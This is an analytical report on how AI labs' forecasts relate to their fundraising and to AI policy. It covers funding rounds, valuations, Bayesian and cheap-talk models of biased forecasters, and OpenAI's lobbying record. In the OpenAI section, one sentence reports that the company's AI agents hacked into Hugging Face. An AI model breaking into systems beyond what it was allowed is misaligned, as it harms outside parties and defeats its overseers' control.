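# AI companies' forecasts, their fundraising and their influence on AI policy

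## The companies, their funding and their routes to policymakers

Companies that build advanced AI publish forecasts about how soon it will do an engineer's work, how much it will add to the economy, and how a proposed law would affect their country's lead in AI. Investors use these forecasts to judge what the companies are worth, and legislators and officials use them to decide what rules the companies should face. A company therefore benefits with both groups when they believe a forecast that suits it. This is a reason to check the forecast, though it is not evidence that the forecast is false.

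A forward-looking claim is a statement about what will happen, such as what AI will be able to do by a certain date or what a law will cause. A policy request is what a company asks a government to do or not to do. Companies usually offer the claim in support of the request, but the request can be a bad idea even if the claim is right. For example, a company might correctly forecast very capable AI and use that forecast to ask for an unwise subsidy or exemption.

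### The frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete with Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek was close to a $12 billion funding round in October 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

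OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) named Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as the anchor investors in its largest funding round, which closed in March 2026, and reported that individuals had invested more than $3 billion through their banks. Its shares do not yet trade on a stock exchange. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Altman postponed a listing planned for 2026 after OpenAI's AI agents hacked into the software platform Hugging Face.

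Anthropic makes the Claude models. Researchers who had left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely founded the company in 2021, led by Dario Amodei. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led its February 2026 funding round (Anthropic, 2026). That November, it became the first company devoted mainly to frontier AI to list its shares. Its suppliers also invest in it. Nvidia and Microsoft pledged up to $15 billion in November 2025, according to Caproasia. Alongside the listing, Anthropic sold shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing (Anthropic, 2026). A supplier that invests can get part of its money back as orders, so the price it pays for shares is weaker evidence of a lab's prospects than the price a pension fund pays.

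xAI has belonged since February 2026 to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, whose value The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put at $1.25 trillion after the merger. SpaceX listed its shares in June. Most of its revenue comes from the satellite internet service Starlink, and Musk kept control of it, as The Straits Times' *Elon Musk’s SpaceX prices record US$75 billion IPO at US$135 a share* describes.

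Google and Meta fund their AI from advertising. Google's parent Alphabet reported a net profit of about $100 billion for 2024, and Meta about $62 billion. Labs inside these companies do not have to win over new investors every few months to keep their computers running, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do. SpaceX falls somewhere in between, with revenue of $18.7 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B*.

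The difference is one of degree, because Google and Meta have shareholders too. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) notes that worry about AI spending pulled down both companies' share prices in the autumn of 2026. Google also owns Anthropic stock. Still, the contrast allows a rough test. If researchers whose employer needs no new investors make much the same forecasts as OpenAI, fundraising alone cannot explain those forecasts.

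### Four numbers that people confuse

**Money raised** is what investors pay for shares, but even this can include money they have only promised. OpenAI described the $122 billion of its March round as "committed capital", and $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion commitment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. AGI loosely means AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Rounds can also overlap. The $65 billion that Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier.

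The amount first reported for a stock market listing is rarely the final total, because the banks that manage the sale usually hold an option to buy extra shares. Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion when the company set the price, the figure in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and $93.5 billion once the banks had used their option. SpaceX's total rose from $75 billion to $85.7 billion in the same way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Final IPO Tally Shifts Upward to $85.7 Billion* (2026). About $1.9 billion of Anthropic's $93.5 billion went to existing shareholders who sold some of their own stock, rather than to the company.

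A company's **valuation** is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. By 12 November 2026 OpenAI had raised $15 billion in its newest round, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, so the $1.25 trillion figure is based on the price paid by investors who bought little more than 1% of the company.

A "pre-money" valuation excludes the new cash from a funding round, and a "post-money" valuation includes it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* gave a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The round eventually raised $122 billion, which accounts for the $852 billion valuation the company announced in March. The newer $1.25 trillion figure is pre-money, according to The Paypers. A listed company's valuation also depends on which shares are counted. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion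 based on existing shares and about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts stock options and restricted stock.

**Revenue** is what customers pay over a period. Labs prefer to quote a run rate, which is the sales of a recent short period scaled up to twelve months. Anthropic (2025) reported a run rate of over $5 billion in August 2025, and its revenue for that whole year was $4.58 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The gap was far wider a year later, with about $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. Both are legitimate measures, but a run rate is also a small forecast, since it assumes that sales will continue at the latest pace.

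An AI company can have large revenue and still lose money. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes the cost of shares it gives to staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Business Today wrongly attributed Anthropic's $80 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 largely to the cost of computing, on which Anthropic spent only about $9 billion in those months. The net loss includes accounting items for bonds that convert into shares, and the company made an operating profit in the second quarter.

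**Computing commitments** are contracts to pay for chips and data centre capacity in future years. Anthropic has signed for nearly $900 billion, about half of it due by 2030 and the rest by 2045. OpenAI has spoken of more than $1.4 trillion. Neither company has that money. Anthropic's commitments are about eleven times its run rate, so it will have to pay them out of future sales or new capital.

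The table gives the main rounds and listings. Nobody should add up the third column, since some of the money appears in it twice.

| Date | Company and event | Money raised | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI, investment by Microsoft | about $10 billion over several years | not given | press reports |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, investment by Amazon | up to $4 billion | not given | Amazon's announcement |
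| October 2024 | OpenAI, private round | $6.6 billion | $157 billion post-money | OpenAI's announcement |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, private round | $40 billion | $300 billion post-money | OpenAI's announcement |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, private round | $13 billion | $183 billion post-money | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Anthropic, pledge by Nvidia and Microsoft | up to $15 billion | $350 billion | Caproasia |
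| Early 2026 | xAI, private round | $20 billion | not given | Nairametrics |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, private round | $30 billion | $380 billion post-money | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, latest completed round | $122 billion committed | $852 billion post-money | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, private round | $65 billion | $965 billion post-money | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, listing | $75 billion at pricing; $85.7 billion in the end | $1.77 trillion | The Straits Times; Broadband Breakfast |
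| November 2026 | OpenAI, reported round, still open on 1 December | $15 billion of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion pre-money | Asianet Newsable; Exame |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, listing | $81.3 billion at pricing, $93.5 billion in the end; plus $26 billion placed privately | $1.5 trillion fully diluted | Khaleej Times; Anthropic |

### Why a forecast is part of what investors buy

A share is a claim on future profits. The textbook formula for a company's value, V, adds those profits up and discounts each for the wait: V = C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + …, where C is the profit available to shareholders in each year and r is the yearly return they demand. If they demand 10%, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to earn $150 billion a year forever, starting next year. If the profits start five years later, it has to earn about $240 billion a year. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million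 in the third quarter of 2026. Almost all of what its new shareholders paid for depends on future profits, and their information about those profits comes largely from forecasts, many of them the company's own.

The Paypers reports that in early October 2026 prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and some talked of $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Two weeks later the company listed at $1.5 trillion, and its value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day of trading. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion during October, while the estimates were falling. Some of the movement was market mood and had little to do with AI, but current sales can hardly account for swings of that size.

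Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which invested roughly $1.5 billion in Anthropic before the listing, told Reuters that most of the value will go to whoever is at the frontier, and that Anthropic arguably has the best chance of staying there. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. SpaceX estimated its total potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion from AI, although most of its revenue now comes from Starlink. Amazon's $35 billion is tied to a forecast by contract, since the arrival of AGI would release the money.

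Anthropic's valuation has fallen relative to its run rate, from about 37 times in September 2025 to 27 times in February 2026 (on the $14 billion run rate in The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*), 21 times in May and 19 times at the listing. Investors who bought in late 2026 therefore got more existing revenue for each dollar than those who bought a year earlier. Some forecasts that helped to sell the shares also came true. In December 2025 Amodei told *Fortune* that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). By the third quarter of 2026 it had, with roughly $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion.

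Going public may also make exaggeration riskier. In Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026), Songyee Yoon, who runs a fund that invests in AI, told NPR that early investors buy possibilities and promise, while investors in public markets care more about profits. A listed company has to publish results every quarter, and a failed forecast will show up in them. Amodei seems aware of this. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* describes an event where Amodei said the best advice he had received about going public was never to let a company be worth more than it really is.

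Investors' expectations about policy also affect AI companies' valuations. OpenAI first sought $30 billion or more at a $1.4 trillion valuation in its latest round but had to accept less. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* links the change in investors' mood partly to fears that the US midterm elections would bring new obstacles to building data centres. A lab that depends on outside capital therefore has a financial interest in what investors expect governments to do, as well as in the rules they pass.

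### Routes from a company to a rule

A company's forecast can reach the people who write rules in several ways:

- Testimony: an executive reads a statement to a legislative committee and answers its members' questions, usually in public.
- Written comments: an agency drafts a rule or a plan and asks for views, and the company files a document that anyone can read.
- Lobbying: employees or hired firms press the company's case in private meetings; US law makes them disclose the spending and the subject, but not the conversation.
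- Election money: executives and investors give to candidates, and they and their companies can give to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.
- Hiring of officials: the company employs people who used to write or enforce the rules, and some of its own staff move into government.
- Published essays: an executive puts a forecast and a proposal before everyone at once, as Amodei did in September 2026 when he urged rival labs to slow down.
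- Expert advice: staff brief officials, sit on advisory boards and help to design tests, often because the government has few specialists of its own.

Research on the labs' influence relies more on their public testimony, comments and essays, which are dated texts that anyone can later compare with events. Private meetings and job offers leave very little record, so this research will tend to miss cases where a company asked for something different in private.

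### What it would take to show regulatory capture

Critics of the labs often accuse them of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or one firm in it, at the public's expense. An industry may get a rule weakened or blocked, or an established firm may welcome a strict rule because it can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. A licence that cost $20 million a year would hardly matter to a company with $17 billion of revenue in a quarter, but it would put most start-ups out of business.

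Regulatory capture is an outcome, so a motive does not prove it. Anyone alleging it must identify a decision, which can be a decision to do nothing, and say what a regulator serving the public would have done instead. This is the hard part with AI, because people who disagree about how dangerous the technology is will also disagree about what the public needs. The accuser must then show that the firm gains from the difference between the two decisions, and that the actual decision would have been different without the firm's efforts.

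Much of the evidence offered for regulatory capture falls short of proof. A lab's support for a law is weak evidence if academics and consumer groups wanted the same law for their own reasons. The charge that a law shuts out small developers is weak if the law exempts them. An exemption that only one company can use, that nobody else asked for, and that matches wording the company supplied would be much stronger evidence. It is also easier to show that a firm tried to capture a regulator than that it succeeded, and an accuser should say which the evidence supports.

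Doing business with a government does not give a company control over it. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction, but Amodei refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which WGCU notes it had previously done only to foreign adversaries.

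## How much a forecast from an interested party should count

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief when new evidence comes in. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that AI will be able to do most of a software engineer's job within two years. A frontier lab then forecasts that it will. The legislator thinks the lab would make this forecast with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, because the forecast helps the lab raise money either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability to about 27%. An outside group then tests the lab's newest model on real engineering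 work and gets a result that is eight times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. This raises the odds to 3 and the probability to 75%. The test alone would have raised the probability from 20% to 67%, so it accounts for most of the change.

If the lab would make the forecast with probability 0.9 whether or not it were true, the likelihood ratio is 1. The forecast is then no evidence either way, and the legislator's estimate should stay at 20%. People often lower their estimate because of who made a forecast, which is right only if the forecaster is more likely to make it when it is false.

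With the original numbers, the legislator would learn more from a lab's silence than from its forecast. Silence has a probability of 0.1 if the forecast is true and 0.4 if it is false, so it should lower the probability the legislator gives the forecast from 20% to about 6%. A lab therefore deserves a lot of attention when it drops a forecast that was helping it raise money.

Nobody can measure the 0.6, the probability that a lab would make the same forecast if its research were going badly, and much of the argument about the labs' credibility is about how high it is. The sociologist Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Why Tech Hype Is Rising* that venture capital depends on exaggeration, because inflated expectations raise valuations and higher valuations attract more capital. He cites a November 2025 letter in which scientists and AI scholars objected that Ursula von der Leyen, the president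 of the European Commission, had repeated tech leaders' claim that AI would reach human reasoning by 2026. The letter attributed such claims to the chief executives' financial needs. Those needs are a good reason to set the probability high. To show that it is as high as when research is going well, the critics would need evidence that the same executives would have made the same forecasts if their research had been going badly.

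Von der Leyen's repetition of the claim should not count as a second piece of evidence, because the multiplication works only when each item adds new information. If five labs make the same forecast and a listener multiplies by 1.5 for each one, the result is 7.6, almost the weight of the outside test. But the five labs hire from the same pool, read the same papers and seek money from the same investors, so most of that weight is double counting.

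### What free talk can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a well-informed party can tell someone whose interests differ from its own. They modeled what economists call cheap talk, where lying carries no direct penalty and nobody can check what is said.

A sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and can stand for how capable AI will be in two years. The sender gives a message to a receiver, say a legislator, who then picks an action a, which can stand for how much to prepare. The legislator wants a to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between a and the value they wanted.

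The sender cannot credibly report the exact number. If the legislator believed such reports, a sender with a bias of 0.1 that saw 0.5 would report 0.6 and get what it wanted. The legislator would learn to subtract 0.1, the sender would add more, and the reports would soon be uninformative.

A sender that would lie about the exact number can still be truthful about a rough category. In an example from *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture (Wolitzky, 2024), a sender with a bias of 0.1 can credibly say "low" when θ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. A legislator who hears "low" picks the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "high" picks 0.65. A sender that sees exactly 0.3 would like the action to be 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. If θ is below 0.3, the sender does better by saying "low", and if θ is above 0.3, it does better by saying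 "high".

The dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b, where b is the bias, so it moves down as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, the "low" category disappears, and the sender can convey nothing. Finer categories need a smaller bias. Each category has to be 4b wider than the one below it, so at a bias of 0.1 three categories would need a scale at least 1.2 long, but the scale is only 1 long. Dean (2017) derives the general condition in *Cheap Talk*, which amounts to 2bN(N − 1) < 1 for N messages.

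The "low" message covers less than a third of the scale and the "high" message covers the rest. In *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at Stanford on company disclosure, Smith points out that a firm in this model gives more precise information when it is doing badly. An admission that progress has slowed should therefore count for more than a boast. A lab that fears a strict law can have the opposite bias, because it has reason to make its models sound tame. The dividing line then moves to 0.7, which makes an alarming statement the more precise one.

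A forecaster that always wants the strongest possible response from its audience can convey nothing about the true level of what it is forecasting, however much it knows. A company selling shares comes close to this, but its comparisons may still be believable. In Wolitzky's example, a seller with two products who wants a sale, and does not care which product is sold, can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a lab's view that AI will take over programming before legal work may deserve more trust than its date for either. Wolitzky doubts how robust this result is, since it fails if the seller has even a slight preference between the products.

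Speaking to two audiences at once can also keep a speaker honest. Smith describes a 1994 model by the accounting researcher Frank Gigler of a firm that must sell stock before it starts production. If the firm says demand is strong, investors pay more for the stock, but a competitor also hears this and produces more. Neither audience could believe what the firm told it in private, but a public statement can be informative because exaggerating demand would also lead the competitor to produce more. Labs speak to investors and governments at once. Their forecasts of very powerful AI are more believable if the government is likely to respond with a rule that would hurt the lab, and less believable if it is likely to respond with a subsidy.

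Whatever the sender's bias, the model also has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to choose its words carefully. Legislators could bring this about by dismissing everything the labs say.

The model assumes that the sender knows the future and that the receiver knows the sender's bias, and neither is true of real labs and legislators. The 0.3 and the 0.25 are therefore not estimates of any real quantity. The useful result is that a moderately biased company can be trusted on broad categories, but its exact dates and percentages deserve little weight.

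### Claims that others can check, and claims that cost something

Economists also study verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. An example is a model's score on a test that anyone can rerun. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of verifiable disclosure to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

When everyone knows that a company has a test score, keeping it secret does not help the company much. The company with the best score will publish it. The audience then assumes that the silent companies have average scores at best, so the best of those will publish too, and so on until the audience takes silence to mean the worst score. This reasoning fails if the audience does not know whether the score exists, or if the company has another reason to keep quiet. AI companies often have such a reason, since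 details of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals.

Companies can also mislead by choosing which true results to publish. Suppose a test comes out well 80% of the time if a claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, which gives the likelihood ratio of 8 used earlier. A lab runs ten independent tests like this and publishes only the best result. At least one test will come out well nearly 100% of the time if the claim is true, but also 65% of the time if it is false. The ratio drops to about 1.5, no better than for the lab's own word. It therefore matters who chose the tests and whether anyone promised in advance to publish all of them.

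A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe what they were saying. Dean stresses that the cost has to differ between honest and dishonest speakers. A contract for computing power can meet that condition, because a lab that expects huge sales expects to pay the bill from them, while a bluffing lab would be heading for bankruptcy. Anthropic's computing commitments are about eleven times its yearly run rate, which is evidence that its managers expect very fast growth. The evidence would be weaker if the company could cancel the contracts cheaply or resell the capacity. Shareholders would also bear much of any loss, which makes the commitments a weaker sign of what the managers believe.

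Accepting a loss for a belief shows that a person is sincere, but people have lost fortunes on sincere mistakes. It also shows sincerity only on the matter in question. When Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons, the company suffered for it. That is good evidence that he meant what he said about those weapons, but it has no bearing on whether his forecasts are accurate.

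### Bootleggers and Baptists

A policy request that comes with a forecast needs to be assessed separately from the forecast. The best-known account of how moral and commercial motives mix in regulation comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. When he joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he found that some businesses were afraid he would get rid of costly ones he had expected them to fight.

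Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates how groups with different motives can support the same law, using the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition for a day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

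The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory does not imply that the Baptists are wrong, although critics of the labs use the phrase as an accusation. Drinking did the same harm whether or not bootleggers profited from the law. That a company would gain from an AI safety rule is therefore little evidence about whether the rule is good. As with regulatory capture, it matters more whether people with no money at stake wanted the same text.

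Opponents of regulation also include both of Yandle's groups, the bootleggers and the Baptists. A Baptist can sincerely believe that a law would give China the lead in AI, and a bootlegger, such as a company that would save money without the law, can repeat the argument. The two groups overlap in AI, because an executive who founded a company out of concern about AI and now owns a large stake in it belongs to both.

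### What companies say before they sell shares

In *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, Lang and Lundholm (2000) studied 41 small, publicly traded industrial firms that raised money by selling more shares in 1992. Starting six months before the sale, the firms published far more about themselves, especially in the categories where they had the most freedom over what to disclose. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling.

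Lang and Lundholm compared firms that suddenly increased their publicity before a share sale with firms that kept it at the usual level. Share prices rose beforehand in both groups. When the sale was announced, shares in the firms that had increased their publicity fell much further than those of comparable companies, and they continued to do badly afterwards. Shares in the other firms fell only slightly and then had normal returns. Lang and Lundholm read this as a sign that the extra publicity may have been hype and that it may have worked. But the firms did not make more forecasts, which securities law discouraged at the time, so this well-known result is about publicity in general.

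Later work on forecasts is more mixed. *The Changing Information Environment and Disclosure De-regulation* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2011) found that before 2002 companies issued more good-news forecasts ahead of share sales than similar companies did, and that more good news was followed by worse returns. Both patterns faded after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial reporting. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relaxed its limits on what companies could say before a sale. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) found that companies then issued about 36% more forecasts before selling shares. The news was disproportionately good, but it did not predict poor returns. The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell also narrowed by about 17%, a sign that investors were better informed. The researchers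 warn that their small sample could have missed some hype.

All of these companies already published regular accounts, so investors could check what managers told them. When a firm is going public, investors have less to check those claims against. *Voluntary Disclosure and Firm Visibility* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study by Michael Dambra, Bryce Schonberger and Charles Wasley of roughly 600 US listings from 2004 to 2014. Firms that issued more press releases before filing got more attention from analysts and journalists and tended to raise their offer price, but there was little sign that investors were less uncertain about them.

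The worst forecasting record belongs to companies that went public by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises money and then looks for a business to buy. Forecasts made this way long had more legal protection than those made in an ordinary listing. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) found that firms met only 35% of the revenue projections whose date had passed. On average the firms projected growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently listed in the ordinary way had grown by 41%. The projections reached nearly four years ahead, but in the year after the merger only 38% of the firms gave any forecast, and those forecasts covered about seven months on average. Researchers at the University at Buffalo (2022) studied 142 such mergers and found that extreme projections attracted small investors and that the companies then fell well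 short of those projections.

Banning such projections may still be a mistake. *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports Yuchi Yao's simulation of a 2024 SEC rule that made projections legally riskier. In the simulation, the rule saved less sophisticated investors about $5.75 billion but cost private companies about $9.8 billion in value, because some of them lost a way of raising money. Detailed forecasts helped expert investors, who could test the assumptions behind them.

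The bias in a forecast seems to depend a great deal on how far ahead the forecast is. *Biases in Multi-Year Management Financial Forecasts*, a study of private companies with venture capital, found that their revenue forecasts for the next year were slightly too low and their five-year forecasts were far too high. The errors were larger at companies whose assets were harder to verify, a description that fits AI labs quite well.

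These figures are only a starting point for judging the labs, because weak companies may have been especially drawn to SPACs and none of the studies looked at forecasts of what a technology would be able to do. The labs have also broken the usual pattern at least once. Anthropic's run rate grew about sixteenfold between August 2025 and October 2026, and anyone who had reduced its forecasts to the growth of an ordinary new listing would have greatly underestimated it.

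### What insiders know and what founders believe

Defenders of the labs reply that lab staff know more than anyone else. Staff use models before the public does and see which training methods are working, so they are probably the best-informed people in the world about what the next model will do in six months. They have less of an advantage in forecasting unemployment or economic growth in five years, which will depend on customers and governments as well as on the technology.

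However, knowing more does not make someone more believable. The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the true state, θ, perfectly but conveys nothing once the bias reaches 0.25. AI companies' inside knowledge is a strong reason to let outsiders see their AI models.

*AGI Hype*, an essay on an online forum, answers the point about insiders differently. It notes that universities still publish most AI research and that 76% of respondents to a 2025 survey thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This answer is weak because most academics cannot see unreleased models, and the survey asked about one method, so it gives no forecast of when AGI will arrive. The essay's main argument is that talk of AGI suits the industry because, if AGI never comes, laws written for it will leave today's products lightly regulated. One commenter asked whether the author would expect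 the people predicting AGI to behave any differently if it really were close. This is the likelihood ratio again. If honest people and cynics would say the same thing, their saying it is not evidence that AGI is close or that the talk is hype. The author sensibly replied that policymakers should weigh research from the whole field and not rely on company statements alone.

A second defence is that the founders came to their beliefs before the money arrived. People who expect AI to advance rapidly are the most likely to start a company to build it, so the match between founders' beliefs and their interests may have nothing to do with greed. There is also some evidence that founders are more careful than hired managers. Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders* describes a study of companies backed by two large European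 venture investors, along with two experiments on entrepreneurs. However, it concerns revenue forecasts made after the first investment, not predictions of AGI.

The defence makes deliberate lying less likely, but it does little to show that the forecasts are accurate. If only people who expect rapid progress start AI companies, the heads of those companies will expect it whether or not they are right, so their agreement with one another is almost no evidence that they are. Changes in their views are more informative. When someone who has long expected rapid progress moves a forecast date by several years in either direction, they have probably seen something new.

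### Ranking the evidence from outside

Independent evidence comes from people whom the company does not pay or control and whose results it cannot veto. Independence is a matter of degree. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how firmly they can settle a claim about what a model does.

| Kind of evidence | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controlled experiments | Whether giving people a certain model makes them faster or better at certain work | They take months, and a newer model may be out by the time the results appear |
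| 2. Government tests | Whether a model has a dangerous ability, including where the test needs secret knowledge | The public may see only a summary, and the government may want its own country's labs to do well |
| 3. Outside evaluators with access | What an unreleased model can do, and whether the lab's own tests were sound | The lab sets the terms and can refuse access next time |
| 4. Public benchmarks | Which model scores higher on fixed questions, and how fast scores are rising | Questions leak into training data, and a test is narrower than a job |
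| 5. Forecasting panels | What informed people without a stake expect, and how much they disagree | Nobody knows whether they were right until the date has passed |

Controlled experiments come first because chance decides who gets the AI, so a difference between the two groups is hard to explain by anything else. An experiment that a lab runs on its own product has the same good design but is much less independent. The order of the second and third rows is debatable. A government can keep secrets and may have legal powers to demand access, while private evaluators often publish more detail. Private evaluators also vary in their independence, and that of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is disputed.

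The ranking depends on the claim. If a lab forecasts what AI will do in 2030, an experiment on a 2026 model shows only the starting point. Several years of benchmark scores are better evidence of the direction, and a forecasting panel with a good record on earlier questions may be the best guide available. None of the five can establish what effects a law will have. Better evidence for that is what happened where a similar law took effect, including whether companies there did what they had threatened to do.

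### Five questions for each case

1. **What money was the company raising at the time?** This covers rounds under discussion and planned listings as well as completed sales. If the company made the same forecast in years when it was not raising money, the sale is a poor explanation for it.
2. **What exactly did it claim, and by when?** The wording matters, because "could" and "will" are different forecasts and a claim without a date can never fail. Headlines often drop the conditions that a speaker attached.
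3. **What did it ask the government for, and who would gain?** The answer should include rivals and the public, and it should say whether people with no financial stake wanted the same thing.
4. **What could outsiders check?** Some claims came with a model that others could test, and some rested on results that only the company had seen.
5. **What did the speaker risk by being wrong?** A false statement in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, can bring a lawsuit, while a wrong guess in an interview usually costs nothing.

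## OpenAI's positions on regulation, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license companies like OpenAI. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers.

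A licence would have let the government stop OpenAI's most advanced work. It would also have been harder for newcomers to get than for OpenAI, so critics suspected an attempt at regulatory capture. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists two other witnesses, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Marcus had criticized OpenAI for years, but he too asked for a new agency and for safety reviews before release. In Yandle's terms, Marcus was a Baptist who wanted much the same law as OpenAI, the suspected bootlegger.

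Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the 21 witnesses at the Senate subcommittee's six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented technology companies. Leach argues that the witnesses' stories about AI's future made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American.

### Lighter rules in Brussels

Eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then a draft. By 26 May he had withdrawn the remark and said the company had no plans to leave. Documents published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) later showed that OpenAI had spent a year trying to change the Act.

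The draft law put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose output could pass for a person's. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and freedom to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a new assessment.

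The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so the outcome does not show that OpenAI caused the change. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. The final Act of 2024 nevertheless required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, secure them and report serious incidents.

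Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation but refused to let them turn its safety practices into a legal minimum. The timing weakens this criticism a little, because OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT. A company can also, without contradicting itself, want licences for a future model that might copy itself and no extra paperwork for one that drafts exam questions. The London remark is harder to excuse, because Altman made it within days of asking senators for stricter regulation.

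### The California letter and the 2025 hearing

In 2024 California's legislature came close to imposing binding safety duties on frontier labs through SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter of 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state".

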